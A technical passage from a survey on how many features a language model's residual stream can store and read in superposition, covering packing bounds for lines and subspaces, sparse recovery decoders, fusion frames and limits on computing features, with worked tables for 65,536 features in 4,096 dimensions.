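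| Count for lines, d = 4096 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma | 2 | 67 |
| Guaranteed by one random draw | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Guaranteed by adding lines one at a time | 7 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| Upper limit, linear programming | 10³¹ | 10¹⁰² |
| Upper limit, Alon's argument | 10²²⁰ | 10⁶⁵⁰ |

The maximum at δ = 0.1 therefore lies between about 10¹⁰ and 10³¹, far above the 65,536 features of the running case.

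### The theorem of Engels and colleagues

Engels and colleagues extend the count to subspaces. Their lower bound builds each subspace out of nearly orthogonal lines.

1. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma provides exp(Cdc²) unit vectors whose cosines are at most c.
2. Divide these vectors into groups of k. Each group spans one subspace, so there are exp(Cdc²)/k subspaces.
3. By the lemma derived earlier for groups of nearly orthogonal vectors, the worst overlap between two of these subspaces is at most ck/(1 − ck).
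4. Setting this equal to δ gives c = δ/(k(1 + δ)). Since 1 + δ is at most 2, the exponent Cdc² is at least Cdδ²/(4k²).

So for any k and δ one can choose at least

(1/k) exp(C₁ d δ²/k²)

subspaces with worst overlap δ. The number is still exponential in d, but the exponent shrinks with the square of k.

At the width of a real model, the construction guarantees very little. With d = 4096 and δ = 0.2, c is 0.083 for planes, and the better formula, exp(dc²/4), gives 1,225 vectors. That is enough for 612 planes, although 2,048 planes fit without any overlap. For k = 4, c is 0.042 and the formula gives only five vectors, enough for one subspace. Choosing the vectors one at a time raises the counts to about 5 million planes but only 32 four-dimensional subspaces.

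The proof of the upper bound starts from N subspaces with worst overlap at most δ. Engels and colleagues cite Alon for the claim that one can choose exp(Ckδ² log(1/δ)) nearly orthogonal vectors inside each subspace. Vectors from different subspaces are nearly orthogonal by assumption, so all the chosen vectors together form one nearly orthogonal set in d dimensions. Alon's limit applies to this set, and dividing by the number of vectors per subspace leaves

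N < exp(C (d − k) δ² log(1/δ))

This is the last line of the proof, but the theorem as printed has a different exponent, d − kδ log(1/δ), which is probably a misprint.

This argument has a gap because Alon's result limits how many nearly orthogonal vectors can exist but does not show that this many do. Small subspaces do not contain large sets of them. At δ = 0.2, the bound in step 2 of Alon's argument allows only two nearly orthogonal vectors in a plane and four in a four-dimensional subspace, no more than an orthonormal basis contains. The division also assumes that the constant C is the same for the existence claim and the limit, which would need a separate proof.

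The argument is easy to repair by taking an orthonormal basis of each subspace. This gives Nk unit vectors in d dimensions with cosines of at most δ, so N is at most 1/k times the limit for lines. The repaired bound is

N ≤ (1/k) exp(C d δ² log(1/δ))

This bound leaves out the small reduction from d to d − k, which would lower the exponent by 0.1% for k = 4 and d = 4096. Combined with the linear programming limit for lines, it allows at most about 10³¹ subspaces of any dimension at δ = 0.1.

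The established upper and lower bounds differ in how they depend on k: the upper bound's exponent hardly changes with k, while the lower bound's falls as 1/k². Engels and colleagues point out that the gap between the bounds is exponentially large.

### Random subspaces

Grouping vectors underestimates how many subspaces fit, because the lemma in step 3 has to allow for all k² cosines between two groups reaching c and reinforcing one another. Random groups almost never come near that case. Drawing the subspaces at random gives a better count. The estimate below combines a standard bound on random matrices with the counting argument used for lines, and is not a published theorem about language models.

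1. For two random subspaces and d much larger than k, the matrix √d U_i^T U_j behaves like a k × k matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1.
2. The largest singular value of such a Gaussian matrix is at most 2√k on average, and it exceeds 2√k + u with probability at most exp(−u²/2).
3. The worst overlap of the pair exceeds δ when this singular value exceeds δ√d. If δ√d is larger than 2√k, the probability is at most exp(−(δ√d − 2√k)²/2).
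4. There are about N²/2 pairs, so an arrangement without a bad pair exists for N up to about exp((δ√d − 2√k)²/4).

For d = 4096, δ√d is 12.8 at δ = 0.2 and 6.4 at δ = 0.1.

| k | Without overlap (d/k) | Grouped vectors, δ = 0.2 | Random subspaces, δ = 0.2 | Random subspaces, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 6 × 10¹⁷ (no grouping needed) | 5 × 10¹² | 126 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 612 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 24 |
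| 4 | 1,024 | 1 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4 |
| 8 | 512 | 0 | 3 × 10⁵ | 1 |

At δ = 0.2 the improvement for planes and larger subspaces is very large. At δ = 0.1 the estimate is useless, because every value in the last column is below the number of subspaces that fit with no overlap. The formula is useful only when δ is well above 2√(k/d), which is 0.031 for lines, 0.063 for k = 4 and 0.088 for k = 8.

The first row shows why the formula is loose. For lines, the matrix has a single entry, whose absolute value averages 0.8, but the formula allows for 2. This reduces the count at δ = 0.2 from 6 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹².

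For small k we can avoid the allowance altogether, because the exact distribution of the singular values is known. Calderbank and colleagues quote it from earlier work in statistics. If λ_1, …, λ_k are the squared cosines of the principal angles between two random subspaces, their joint density is proportional to

∏_{i<j} (λ_i − λ_j) · ∏_i λ_i^(−1/2) (1 − λ_i)^((d−2k−1)/2)

Integrating over all but the largest λ gives the probability p that the worst overlap exceeds δ. With t = δ√d, and for t well above 2√k, it is very nearly

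- 0.80 (1 − δ²)^((d−1)/2) / t for lines;
- 1.25 t (1 − δ²)^((d−3)/2) for planes;
- 0.31 (t⁵ − 4t³ + 6t) (1 − δ²)^((d−7)/2) for k = 4.

The Gilbert–Varshamov argument works for subspaces exactly as for lines, so at least 1/p subspaces fit. The table gives these counts and the largest overlap expected among 65,536 random subspaces.

| k | Guaranteed at δ = 0.1 | Guaranteed at δ = 0.2 | Expected worst overlap, 65,536 random subspaces |
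|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10³⁷ | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10³⁵ | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10³¹ | 0.12 |
| 8 | 130 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 0.14 |

The running case fits at a tolerance of 0.1 for lines, planes and four-dimensional subspaces. The algebraic arrangement described earlier already showed this, since it holds 65,536 subspaces with a worst overlap of at most 1/32. The random count also shows that a network doesn't need such a special arrangement. If it placed 65,536 features at random, the closest two would have a worst overlap between 0.10 and 0.12.

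For k = 8, the argument guarantees only 130 subspaces at δ = 0.1, fewer than the 512 that can be orthogonal. The other values are not maxima either. Copying each coordinate of the Kerdock lines in 1,024 dimensions four times, as in King's construction, gives 525,312 four-dimensional subspaces with a worst overlap of 1/32. This is almost twice the roughly 270,000 that the random argument guarantees at a tolerance three times as large.

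Calderbank and colleagues analyse random subspaces whose dimension is a fixed fraction of d. They prove that if N grows no faster than a power of d, the largest squared overlap stays below about 5.4 k/d as d grows, so δ is at most about 2.3 times √(k/d). They also simulated subspaces of 50 or more dimensions in a space of 1,000, with (1000/k)² random subspaces in each of 1,000 trials. The average worst overlap came fairly close to this limit. The theorem doesn't cover features of two or four dimensions. In the table above, the worst overlap of random subspaces falls from about 6 times √(k/d) for lines to about 3 times √(k/d) for k = 8, so random placement becomes relatively better as k grows.

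### Volume and linear programming bounds for subspaces

Coding theorists have studied the same problem for wireless systems with several antennas, where each message is a subspace and the receiver must tell them apart. They call an arrangement of subspaces a code and measure its size by its rate, ln(N)/d, usually for fixed k as d goes to infinity. Nearly all of these results use chordal distance, so they limit the total overlap T of each pair without separately limiting the worst overlap.

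Under this measure, the Gilbert–Varshamov argument guarantees about

(1 − T/k)^(−kd/2)

subspaces, a result that Bachoc and colleagues attribute to Barg and Nogin. Several upper bounds are known, and they differ mainly in how much of the geometry they use.

- The Hamming bound draws a ball around each subspace with a radius of half the smallest distance. The balls cannot overlap, so their total volume cannot exceed the volume of the whole Grassmannian.
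- Barg and Nogin, in *A Bound on Grassmannian Codes*, improve on this. According to Bachoc and colleagues, they use Blichfeldt's density method, which draws larger balls that may overlap and limits how densely they can cover any one point.
- *Linear Programming Bounds for Codes in Grassmannian Spaces*, by Bachoc, uses the linear programming method and beats the Hamming bound only when the smallest distance is fairly large.
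- Bachoc and colleagues join the k basis vectors of each subspace end to end, which gives a single vector with kd entries, and scale it to length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cosine between two such vectors is at most √(T/k). The subspaces therefore become well-separated points on a sphere, and existing bounds for spheres apply.

We compare the bounds for planes (k = 2) in 4,096 dimensions with T = 0.02. At this tolerance, one active feature of length 1 causes a root-mean-square error of √(T/k) = 0.1 in the readout of another.

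| Result for planes, total overlap at most 0.02 | Number of planes |
|---|---|
| Hamming upper bound | 10²²⁰⁶ |
| Barg and Nogin's upper bound | 10¹⁸⁷ |
| Bachoc's linear programming upper bound | 10¹¹³ |
| Upper bound of Bachoc and colleagues | 10⁶³ |
| Guaranteed by Gilbert–Varshamov | 10¹⁸ |

These formulas are all asymptotic, so they omit factors that can be large at a fixed width. For example, the guaranteed value drops to about 10¹⁶ when we calculate it directly for d = 4096.

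The upper bounds do not help if the tolerance is on the worst overlap δ, because k-dimensional subspaces with worst overlap δ can have a total overlap of up to kδ². At that value, the bound of Bachoc and colleagues has an exponent k times as large as the one for lines. For planes at δ = 0.1, it gives a limit of 10⁶³, while the orthonormal-basis argument gives about 10³¹.

The lower bound is more informative. A pair whose total overlap is at most δ² also has a worst overlap of at most δ, so we can set T = δ². The guaranteed number of subspaces is then (1 − δ²/k)^(−kd/2), which is close to exp(dδ²/2) for every k. For a fixed k and a large enough d, the exponent therefore lies between dδ²/2 and roughly (dδ²/2)(ln(2/δ) + ½) whether the features are lines, planes or four-dimensional subspaces, so it doesn't fall as 1/k². The grouped construction and the exp((δ√d − 2√k)²/4) estimate give smaller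 exponents because of how their proofs work.

At d = 4096 and δ = 0.1, this formula gives about 8 × 10⁸ subspaces for each of k = 1, 2 and 4, but the direct calculation gave 7 × 10⁹ lines and 3 × 10⁵ four-dimensional subspaces. The asymptotic formula drops factors that depend on the dimension of a feature, and these factors are large at the width of a real model.

### Does capacity favour the smallest possible k?

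Engels and colleagues infer from their theorem that, if the lower bound is reasonably tight, models would be "highly incentivized to fit features within the smallest dimensional space possible". They suggest that this could explain the compressed encodings others have found in networks trained on toy problems. They note that the proof treats every feature as having the largest dimension, so the effect would be milder in a real model, where many features may be one-dimensional.

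The condition fails because the lower bound is far from tight. In the grouped construction, moving from lines to four-dimensional subspaces divides the exponent by 16 or more. With the exact distribution, the same change divides the guaranteed count at δ = 0.1 by about 26,000. Extra dimensions reduce the number of features that fit, but in the running case the guaranteed count is still 270,000 subspaces.

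How much a larger subspace dimension k reduces the number of subspaces that fit depends on the tolerance δ. At δ = 0.02, which is above √(k/d) for lines but below it for planes, a stream of width 4,096 can hold at least 8.4 million lines, at most 11,322 planes and at most 1,733 four-dimensional subspaces. Requiring overlaps this small between all features would therefore strongly favor k = 1. At δ = 0.2, at least 10³¹ four-dimensional subspaces fit, so the subspace dimension makes no practical difference.

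The choice of measure can reverse the effect of k. Suppose one active feature may cause a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 in another, so that T/k is at most 0.01. The Gilbert–Varshamov argument then guarantees 7 × 10⁹ lines, about 10¹⁶ planes and more than 10²⁵ four-dimensional subspaces. The number rises with k because there are many more planes than lines to choose from, and because the allowed total overlap T grows with k.

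The limit on how many features a stream can store therefore gives a network little reason to keep its features low-dimensional, unless its tolerance is close to √(k/d). Interference among active features is a more plausible reason, because the typical error found earlier grows with √k and hardly depends on N once N is well above d/k.

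## How many features can be active and still be read

Features can be stored as long as their subspaces overlap little, but reading one requires a decoder that recovers its value from a stream in which s features are active at once. How large s can be depends on what the decoder may do, how accurate it has to be, and whether it must handle every combination of active features or only most of them. Shi and colleagues note that published bounds that seem to conflict often rest on different assumptions about these three things.

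*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) distinguishes recovering a feature's value from detecting whether the feature is active. A linear readout of more features than dimensions cannot recover every value exactly, but applying a threshold to it can still identify the active features without error. If every active feature has length 1 and the threshold is 0.5, detection works as long as every readout's error is below 0.5. So 0.5 is a natural tolerance for the running case, in which 50 of 65,536 features are active.

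### Projection readout in the worst case and the typical case

If s features are active and none has a value longer than 1, interference adds up to at most (s − 1)δ in the readout of an active feature and sδ in the readout of an inactive one. With 50 of 65,536 features active, this limit exceeds the tolerance of 0.5 even at the lowest δ the packing bounds allow.

Some inputs do produce errors of this size. In the arrangement built from the field with 64 elements, U_i^T U_j is √k/64 times a rotation or reflection when the two subspaces come from different sets. Any 49 features from sets other than feature i's can therefore take values whose errors in the readout of feature i all point the same way, giving a total error of 0.77 for k = 1, 1.08 for k = 2 and 1.53 for k = 4.

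Such inputs are very rare. If the features are lines and each value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, all 49 errors have the same sign about once in 3 × 10¹⁴ inputs. The typical error is much smaller, as the fusion frame bound showed.

But even when the typical readout error is small, some of the 65,536 readouts can have large errors on the same input. For random subspaces, the squared error in the readout of an inactive feature is close to s/d times a chi-squared variable, the sum of the squares of k independent standard normal variables. The error exceeds 0.5 when this variable exceeds 0.25 × 4096/50, or about 20.5.

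| k | Worst-case error at the lowest δ | Typical error | Chance that one readout is off by more than 0.5 | Expected number of such readouts per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.22 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 |

Four-dimensional features have twice the typical error of lines but about 66 times as many large errors. The expected number of false positives from a threshold rises from 0.002 with 25 of these features active to roughly 26 with 50 active, so the readout goes from reliable to unusable over a fairly narrow range of s.

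### One linear readout for every input

Projection reads a feature along the same directions the model used to write it. For one-dimensional features, Garg and colleagues instead use a representation vector a_i, which writes feature i's value into the stream, and a separate probe vector b_i, which reads it out. The interference of feature j with feature i is then the dot product of b_i and a_j. Two features with overlapping representation vectors can still be read perfectly if each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector.

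A stream width of order s² log N is enough for one linear map to return every value to within ε, for every input with at most s active features and values between −1 and 1. The proof draws N random directions whose pairwise cosines are all below ε/s, so the errors from s active features add up to less than ε. With s = 50 and ε = 0.5, the cosines must be below 0.01, and the random draw guarantees this at a width of about 440,000.

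They also prove that a width of order (s²/log s) log(N/s) is necessary.

1. Put the dot products of all probes with all representation vectors into an N × N matrix. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are within ε of 1.
2. Suppose d is below the claimed width. By Alon's theorem on matrices close to the identity, any group of N/(4s + 1) features then contains two that interfere by more than ε/s. In the running case, a group of 326 features is large enough.
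3. Draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between every two features that interfere this much. Turán's theorem gives the least number of lines such a graph can have. It follows that one probe picks up more than ε/s from each of at least 2s other features.
4. At least s of these 2s contributions have the same sign. If those s features are active with value 1, the probe reads more than ε for a feature that is inactive.

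When features are simply on or off, adding a bias and then a ReLU, or any other increasing activation function, does not lower this requirement, because such a function can separate active from inactive cases only if a threshold on the linear reading already does. This is consistent with the pentagon in the toy models, where a ReLU makes the features readable only when a single one is active.

The theorem does not specify its constants, but a cruder calculation gives explicit widths. Borobia and colleagues prove that the lower bound on average squared overlap between lines applies to every linear readout that returns each feature at full strength. At least one feature must therefore receive at least that much squared interference on average. If the sum of the squared interference terms is fixed and N exceeds s², the sum of the s largest terms is smallest when all the terms are equal. The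 worst-case error for that feature is then at least s times the lower bound on δ. The same argument works for planes and larger subspaces if we consider the readout direction that receives the most interference.

In the running case, this gives a worst-case error of at least 0.76, 1.09 or 1.55 for some feature, so no linear readout can stay within 0.5 on every input. Staying within 0.5 requires a width of at least 8,700k. The field construction with 128 elements instead of 64 gives 65,536 lines in 16,384 dimensions with δ = 1/128. Copying each coordinate k times turns these lines into k-dimensional subspaces with the same δ, so a width of 16,384k is enough. These figures are calculations, not published theorems.

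At this N, the required width is roughly proportional to k. When N is much larger, the number of features also matters. If we pick one line from each subspace, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to those lines. The estimate for random subspaces in the previous section shows that a width of order s²(k + log N) is enough, so k adds to log N rather than multiplying it.

A linear readout can work even when representation vectors overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues show this by starting from nearly perpendicular vectors, then adding a multiple of one common vector to every representation vector and a multiple of a different common vector to every probe. If both multiples are 3, any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature. The readout still works because the two common vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other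 and to the original vectors. A large measured overlap between feature directions is therefore weak evidence of interference if a later layer can read the features without picking up what they share. However, these probes are about 3.2 times as long as the original vectors, so they pick up 3.2 times as much random noise. If the representation vectors and probes must all have lengths close to 1, each probe has to point almost along its own feature, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

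Borobia and colleagues show that when the directions form a tight frame, projection is already the best linear readout, so separate probes do not reduce average interference. They also computed, for 40 decoder matrices released with trained language models, how many features can be active before some feature becomes unreadable by any linear map with a bias. The matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions of the same number and width. This limit applies to the worst feature and the worst values, so it does not show that readouts usually fail at that point.

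### A typical set of active features

The s² comes from requiring one readout to work for every active set, including sets chosen to make the errors line up. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes the active set, draws the feature directions at random, and asks how often projection readout fails. If the stream contains no noise, all N readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − p when

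d ≥ (2s/ε²) ln(2N/p)

The proof has three steps.

1. The error in the reading of feature i is a sum of at most s terms, each an active value multiplied by the cosine between two random directions. The terms have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum is √(s/d) and not s/√d.
2. The probability that the sum exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2s)).
3. Adding this probability over all N features and setting the total to p gives the formula.

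The required width is of order s log N, linear in the number of active features. For 50 active lines, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives about 6,600. Vompa compared a more precise estimate, based on the normal distribution, with simulations with up to 4,096 features, of which up to 24 were active. The estimate came close to the observed failure rate as failures became rare. For the running case, this kind of estimate gives a width of about 5,500.

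The proof covers only lines, but the chi-squared calculation extends it to subspaces. For random k-dimensional subspaces, a width of

(s/ε²) (√k + √(2 ln(N/p)))²

is enough, which is of order s(k + log N). This is again a calculation and not a published theorem. Using the exact chi-squared distribution instead of the formula gives widths of about 6,300 for planes and 7,500 for k = 4. At the actual width of 4,096, the number of active features that keeps every readout within 0.5 on 99% of inputs is about 37 for lines, 32 for planes and 27 for four-dimensional subspaces.

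The theorem fixes the active set before drawing the feature directions at random, but a trained network uses the same directions for many active sets. If the failure probability is 0.0001 for each active set, at least 99% of random choices of directions still work for at least 99% of the sets. The other sets may include the ones that Garg and colleagues prove must fail, so the two results do not conflict.

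The theorem also assumes that the values do not depend on the directions, which may not hold in a trained model. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions, so each strengthens the reading of the other. But reading a phrase like "Christmas in July" correctly requires the features to be separable without that help.

### Decoders that search for the active features

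All the readouts so far treat the features separately. A nonlinear decoder can instead look for a small set of subspaces that together account for the whole stream. With unlimited precision, this requires very little width. As Eldar and colleagues explain, a description with at most s active subspaces is unique exactly when no choice of vectors from 2s subspaces, not all zero, sums to zero. This requires d to be at least 2sk, and random subspaces meet the condition once d reaches 2sk. For 50 active features, 2sk is 100, 200 or 400 when k is 1, 2 or 4.

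Finding that description is a different matter. There are about 10¹⁷⁶ ways to choose 50 features out of 65,536, and no efficient method is known for the general problem. The usual substitute is to solve

minimize Σ_j ‖z_j‖ subject to Σ_j U_j z_j = x

This is a convex problem, so standard algorithms can solve it. For lines, the objective is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and the method is called basis pursuit. Classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that basis pursuit can recover every set of s active lines exactly with a width of order s log(N/s). Vompa cites a matching lower bound by Ba and colleagues for recovery that tolerates noise. The width needed for nonlinear recovery therefore grows roughly in proportion to s, while the width needed for a single linear readout grows almost as s².

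Eldar and colleagues analyse the convex problem for subspaces, along with a step-by-step method called block orthogonal matching pursuit.

1. Project the stream onto every subspace and select the one with the longest projection.
2. Fit the values of all the selected subspaces jointly, so that they account for as much of the stream as possible, and subtract the result.
3. Repeat with what is left until nothing remains.

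For orthonormal blocks, their condition is sk < (1/μ_B + k)/2, where μ_B is the block coherence, which equals δ/k. Substituting this gives

s < (1 + 1/δ)/2

The condition follows from the same worst-case sums as before. Suppose the longest active value has length 1. The reading for that feature is at least 1 − (s − 1)δ, while the reading for any inactive feature is at most sδ. If (2s − 1)δ is below 1, which is the condition above, the method selects an active feature. The remainder after the fit is still a sum of vectors from the active subspaces and is perpendicular to the subspaces already selected, so the next selection is a new active feature. After s steps, the method has found every active feature and its exact value. The same condition guarantees that the convex problem has the correct solution.

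The results for the running case depend strongly on the arrangement.

| Arrangement of 65,536 features | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ allowed by the packing bounds | 33 | 23 | 16 |
| Algebraic arrangement | 32 | 23 | 16 |
| Random subspaces | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Fifty active features are too many in every case. The guarantee is especially weak for random subspaces, because one unusually close pair among two billion determines δ. But projection readout of random subspaces handles around 30 active features on nearly all inputs, as calculated above.

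At the lowest δ, the number of active features falls roughly as 1/√k, but the number of active dimensions rises from 33 to 46 to 64. Eldar and colleagues emphasise the benefit of using the block structure. With a decoder that treated every basis vector as a separate feature, the algebraic arrangement would guarantee recovery of only 32 active dimensions, which is 16 planes or 8 four-dimensional subspaces.

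The condition is weaker if the vectors within a block are not perpendicular. Let ν be the largest cosine within any block and ρ the largest singular value of the matrix of dot products between any two blocks. The guarantee becomes

s < ½ (1 + (1 − (k − 1)ν)/ρ)

When k = 4 and ν is 1/3 or more, this does not guarantee that even one active feature can be read. Groups of similar vectors from a sparse autoencoder can easily have cosines this high, even when the subspaces they span are well separated. Replacing each group with an orthonormal basis of its span sets ν to zero and makes ρ equal to δ.

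Eldar and colleagues also study a method that needs less computation because it subtracts each projection without refitting the earlier ones. With orthonormal blocks and the same condition on s, it always selects an active feature, and each step removes at least a fraction (1 − (s − 1)δ)/s of the remaining energy. For 23 planes in the algebraic arrangement, this minimum is only about 2.2% per step, so recovering exact values can take many more than 23 steps.

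To cover 50 active features, the condition requires δ to be below 1/99. For 65,536 subspaces, this takes a width of at least about 8,500k, nearly the same as for one linear readout. The guarantee is based only on the worst overlap between pairs of subspaces and assumes that all their errors add in the same direction, so it cannot show the advantage of nonlinear recovery.

### The block restricted isometry property

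A condition on whole active sets can show that advantage. A collection of subspaces has the block restricted isometry property with constant ε for s blocks if, for every choice of s subspaces and all values in them,

(1 − ε) Σ_j ‖z_j‖² ≤ ‖Σ_j U_j z_j‖² ≤ (1 + ε) Σ_j ‖z_j‖²

If the subspaces were orthogonal, the squared length of the stream would equal the sum of the squared lengths of the values, and ε would be zero. The property therefore requires any s of the N subspaces to behave almost as if they were orthogonal, even when all N together are far from orthogonal.

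If the constant for 2s blocks is below 1, two different descriptions with s active features each cannot produce the same stream. Boufounos, Kutyniok and Rauhut prove in *Sparse Recovery from Combined Fusion Frame Measurements* (2009) that if that constant is below 1/3, solving the convex problem recovers every set of s active features exactly.

The worst overlap δ bounds the constant, since ε for s blocks is at most (s − 1)δ. But this bound again assumes that all the errors add up, and in the running case it would guarantee at most 11 active lines. A direct count over random arrangements gives a better bound for large s. The count below combines standard facts about random matrices, and its figures are calculations for the running case.

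1. Fill a d × Nk matrix with independent normal entries of variance 1/d, and let each group of k columns span one subspace.
2. For one choice of 2s blocks, the singular values of the 2sk selected columns all lie within √(2sk/d) + t of 1, except with probability 2 exp(−dt²/2).
3. There are at most (eN/2s)^(2s) choices of 2s blocks. All of them meet the condition at once if dt²/2 is a little larger than 2s ln(eN/2s).

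The required width is of order s(k + log(N/s)). The s log(N/s) term is the width needed to identify which features are active, and the sk term is the width needed to recover their coordinates. If a decoder had to identify every active basis vector separately, the count in step 3 would have 2sk in the exponent, and the width would be of order sk log(N/s).

In the running case, the singular values stay above zero once d exceeds about 2,400 for lines, 2,800 for planes and 3,400 for k = 4. At a width of 4,096, two different sets of 50 active features in a random arrangement therefore always produce different streams. The distance between the streams is at least 0.24 (lines), 0.17 (planes) or 0.08 (k = 4) times the distance between the feature values, which leaves some room for noise. So the stream determines all 50 features, even though no linear readout can recover them reliably on every input.

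Under this proof, guaranteeing that the convex problem finds them takes much more width. The constant falls below 1/3 only at widths of about 81,000 for lines, 95,000 for planes and 117,000 for k = 4. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and the convex method probably works at much smaller ones. They do show that a bound of order s log(N/s) can be worse than one of order s² when s is only 50.

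Checking whether a given matrix has the property is also impractical, because the check involves every set of 2s blocks. *Fusion Frames and the Restricted Isometry Property* (Bodmann, Cahill and Casazza, 2011) describes constructing such vectors explicitly at the sizes needed as a fundamental open problem, and probabilistic methods were then the only way to obtain them.

They also connect the property to the geometry of fusion frames. Suppose the vectors of a tight frame, all of length 1, have the ordinary restricted isometry property (the case k = 1) with constant ε. If we divide them into groups no larger than the sets the property covers, the spans of the groups form a fusion frame whose bounds are within a factor of 1 + ε of the original frame's redundancy. The worst overlap δ between two spans is below 2ε + ε² if their groups together are within the covered size. With ε = 0.1, the coverage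 is even to within 10% and δ is below 0.21. One condition on the individual vectors therefore gives both near-tightness and near-orthogonality, although it is stricter than block-sparse recovery needs.

### Compressed sensing with fusion frames

The compressed sensing results above apply to subspaces grouped into a dictionary, whereas Boufounos and colleagues start from a fusion frame. Their signal is a list of vectors, one in each subspace, of which only a few are nonzero. The decoder receives n measurements, each a differently weighted sum of all these vectors. The nonzero vectors need not be sparse within their subspaces.

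A residual stream fits this description if n = 1 and every weight is 1. This interpretation applies their model to language models, and they do not make that claim.

Each feature i has a list a_i of the n weights with which it enters the measurements, scaled to length 1. Their fusion coherence is the largest value, over all pairs of features, of |a_i · a_j| multiplied by the worst overlap between the two subspaces. Recovery is guaranteed if

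s < (1 + 1/μ_f)/2

where μ_f is the fusion coherence. For n = 1, every |a_i · a_j| is 1, so μ_f equals δ and the condition is the same as for block-sparse recovery. It also applies to subspaces of different dimensions, so a stream that mixes lines, planes and larger features has the same limit, set by its largest worst overlap.

With more than one measurement, two features can be separable even if their subspaces share a line, as long as their lists of weights across the measurements are perpendicular. In a language model, this would require the same feature values to appear in several stream vectors, such as those at different tokens or layers, in different, known proportions.

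Boufounos and colleagues also prove that, for typical values, where the active vectors have random normal coordinates, the probability of failure falls exponentially with k, because a larger subspace gives more evidence about whether it is active. However, the bound on this probability contains a term of at least s exp(−k/4). With s = 50 active features, this term is below 1 only if k exceeds 15, so the result guarantees nothing for circles. The result also requires enough measurements to separate the active features by their weights, which a single stream vector cannot provide.

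### The width required under each assumption

The widths below are for 50 active features out of 65,536. Except in the first row, the formulas leave out constants and the dependence on the tolerance.

| What the readout must achieve | Width for general k | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different active sets give different streams, with unlimited precision | 2sk | 100 | 200 | 400 | Uniqueness condition quoted by Eldar and colleagues; calculated for random subspaces |
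| Different active sets give streams that are some distance apart | s(k + log(N/s)) | 2,400 | 2,800 | 3,400 | Calculated; sufficient |
| Projection stays within 0.5 on 99% of inputs | s(k + log N) | 5,500 | 6,300 | 7,500 | Order proved by Vompa for k = 1; the rest calculated |
| One linear readout stays within 0.5 on every input | At least s²(k + log(N/s)/log s), at most s²(k + log N) | 8,700 to 16,400 | 17,400 to 32,800 | 34,700 to 65,500 | Order proved by Garg and colleagues for k = 1; the rest calculated |
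| Exact recovery, guaranteed by the worst overlap | At least s²k | At least 8,500 | At least 17,100 | At least 34,100 | Condition proved by Eldar and colleagues, combined with the floor on δ |
| Exact recovery by the convex method, guaranteed by block restricted isometry | s(k + log(N/s)) | 81,000 | 95,000 | 117,000 | Condition proved by Boufounos and colleagues; widths calculated, sufficient |

The actual width of 4,096 meets the first two requirements but not the other four. Fifty active features are therefore somewhat too many for projection to read all of them reliably, although a decoder with unlimited computation could recover them. A network has many layers, so it might come closer to the second row than a single readout can. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding. Standard sparse autoencoders read every feature in one linear step followed by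 an increasing activation function, so they may miss features that the model itself can recover.

### Why computing is harder than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, such as whether two features are both active, and write the results back to the stream. Shi and colleagues review a bound on this by Adler and Shavit, which comes from counting the functions a network can implement. A network that can output N features in any order must have at least N! different settings of its weights. For 65,536 features, this means the weights must hold about 950,000 bits. The number of weights in a fixed number of layers grows as d², so such a network can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features, while the number of features that fit at a fixed overlap grows exponentially with d.

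A 4096 × 4096 matrix with one bit per weight has enough possible settings to assign a different one to each ordering of about 900,000 outputs. More bits per weight or more layers would raise that limit. By comparison, at least 7 billion lines fit in 4096 dimensions with pairwise overlaps of at most 0.1.

The bound applies to a network that must be able to compute any function in a large family, and one particular function may need much less. Hänni and colleagues construct a single layer whose neurons let one linear map read, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active, and the readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both. Other active features can also make these neurons fire, so the method needs sparse inputs and many neurons. When each input has its own coordinate,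 the required width is of order (log N)⁸. For 65,536 features this is about 4 billion, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant, so the result has little bearing on networks of realistic size.

In Adler and Shavit's construction, the network's width also grows with the number of active features. If at most two features are active, a width of about √N log N is enough to compute any chosen list of N such pairs. For a larger number s of active features, the width grows by an additional factor of order s · 2^s · log N, which is above 10¹⁶ for s = 50.

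Computing with many active features is hard partly because a neuron reads the stream through one linear probe, so interference enters the calculation before the nonlinear step can remove it. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer has only as many probes as neurons. In the running case, an MLP layer four times as wide as the stream has 16,384 neurons, a quarter of the number of stored features. Errors can also accumulate from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with one that corrects errors. According to their proof sketch, imitating a circuit of width n this way takes a width of about n^(2/3) s², so the required width again grows with the square of the number of active features, s.

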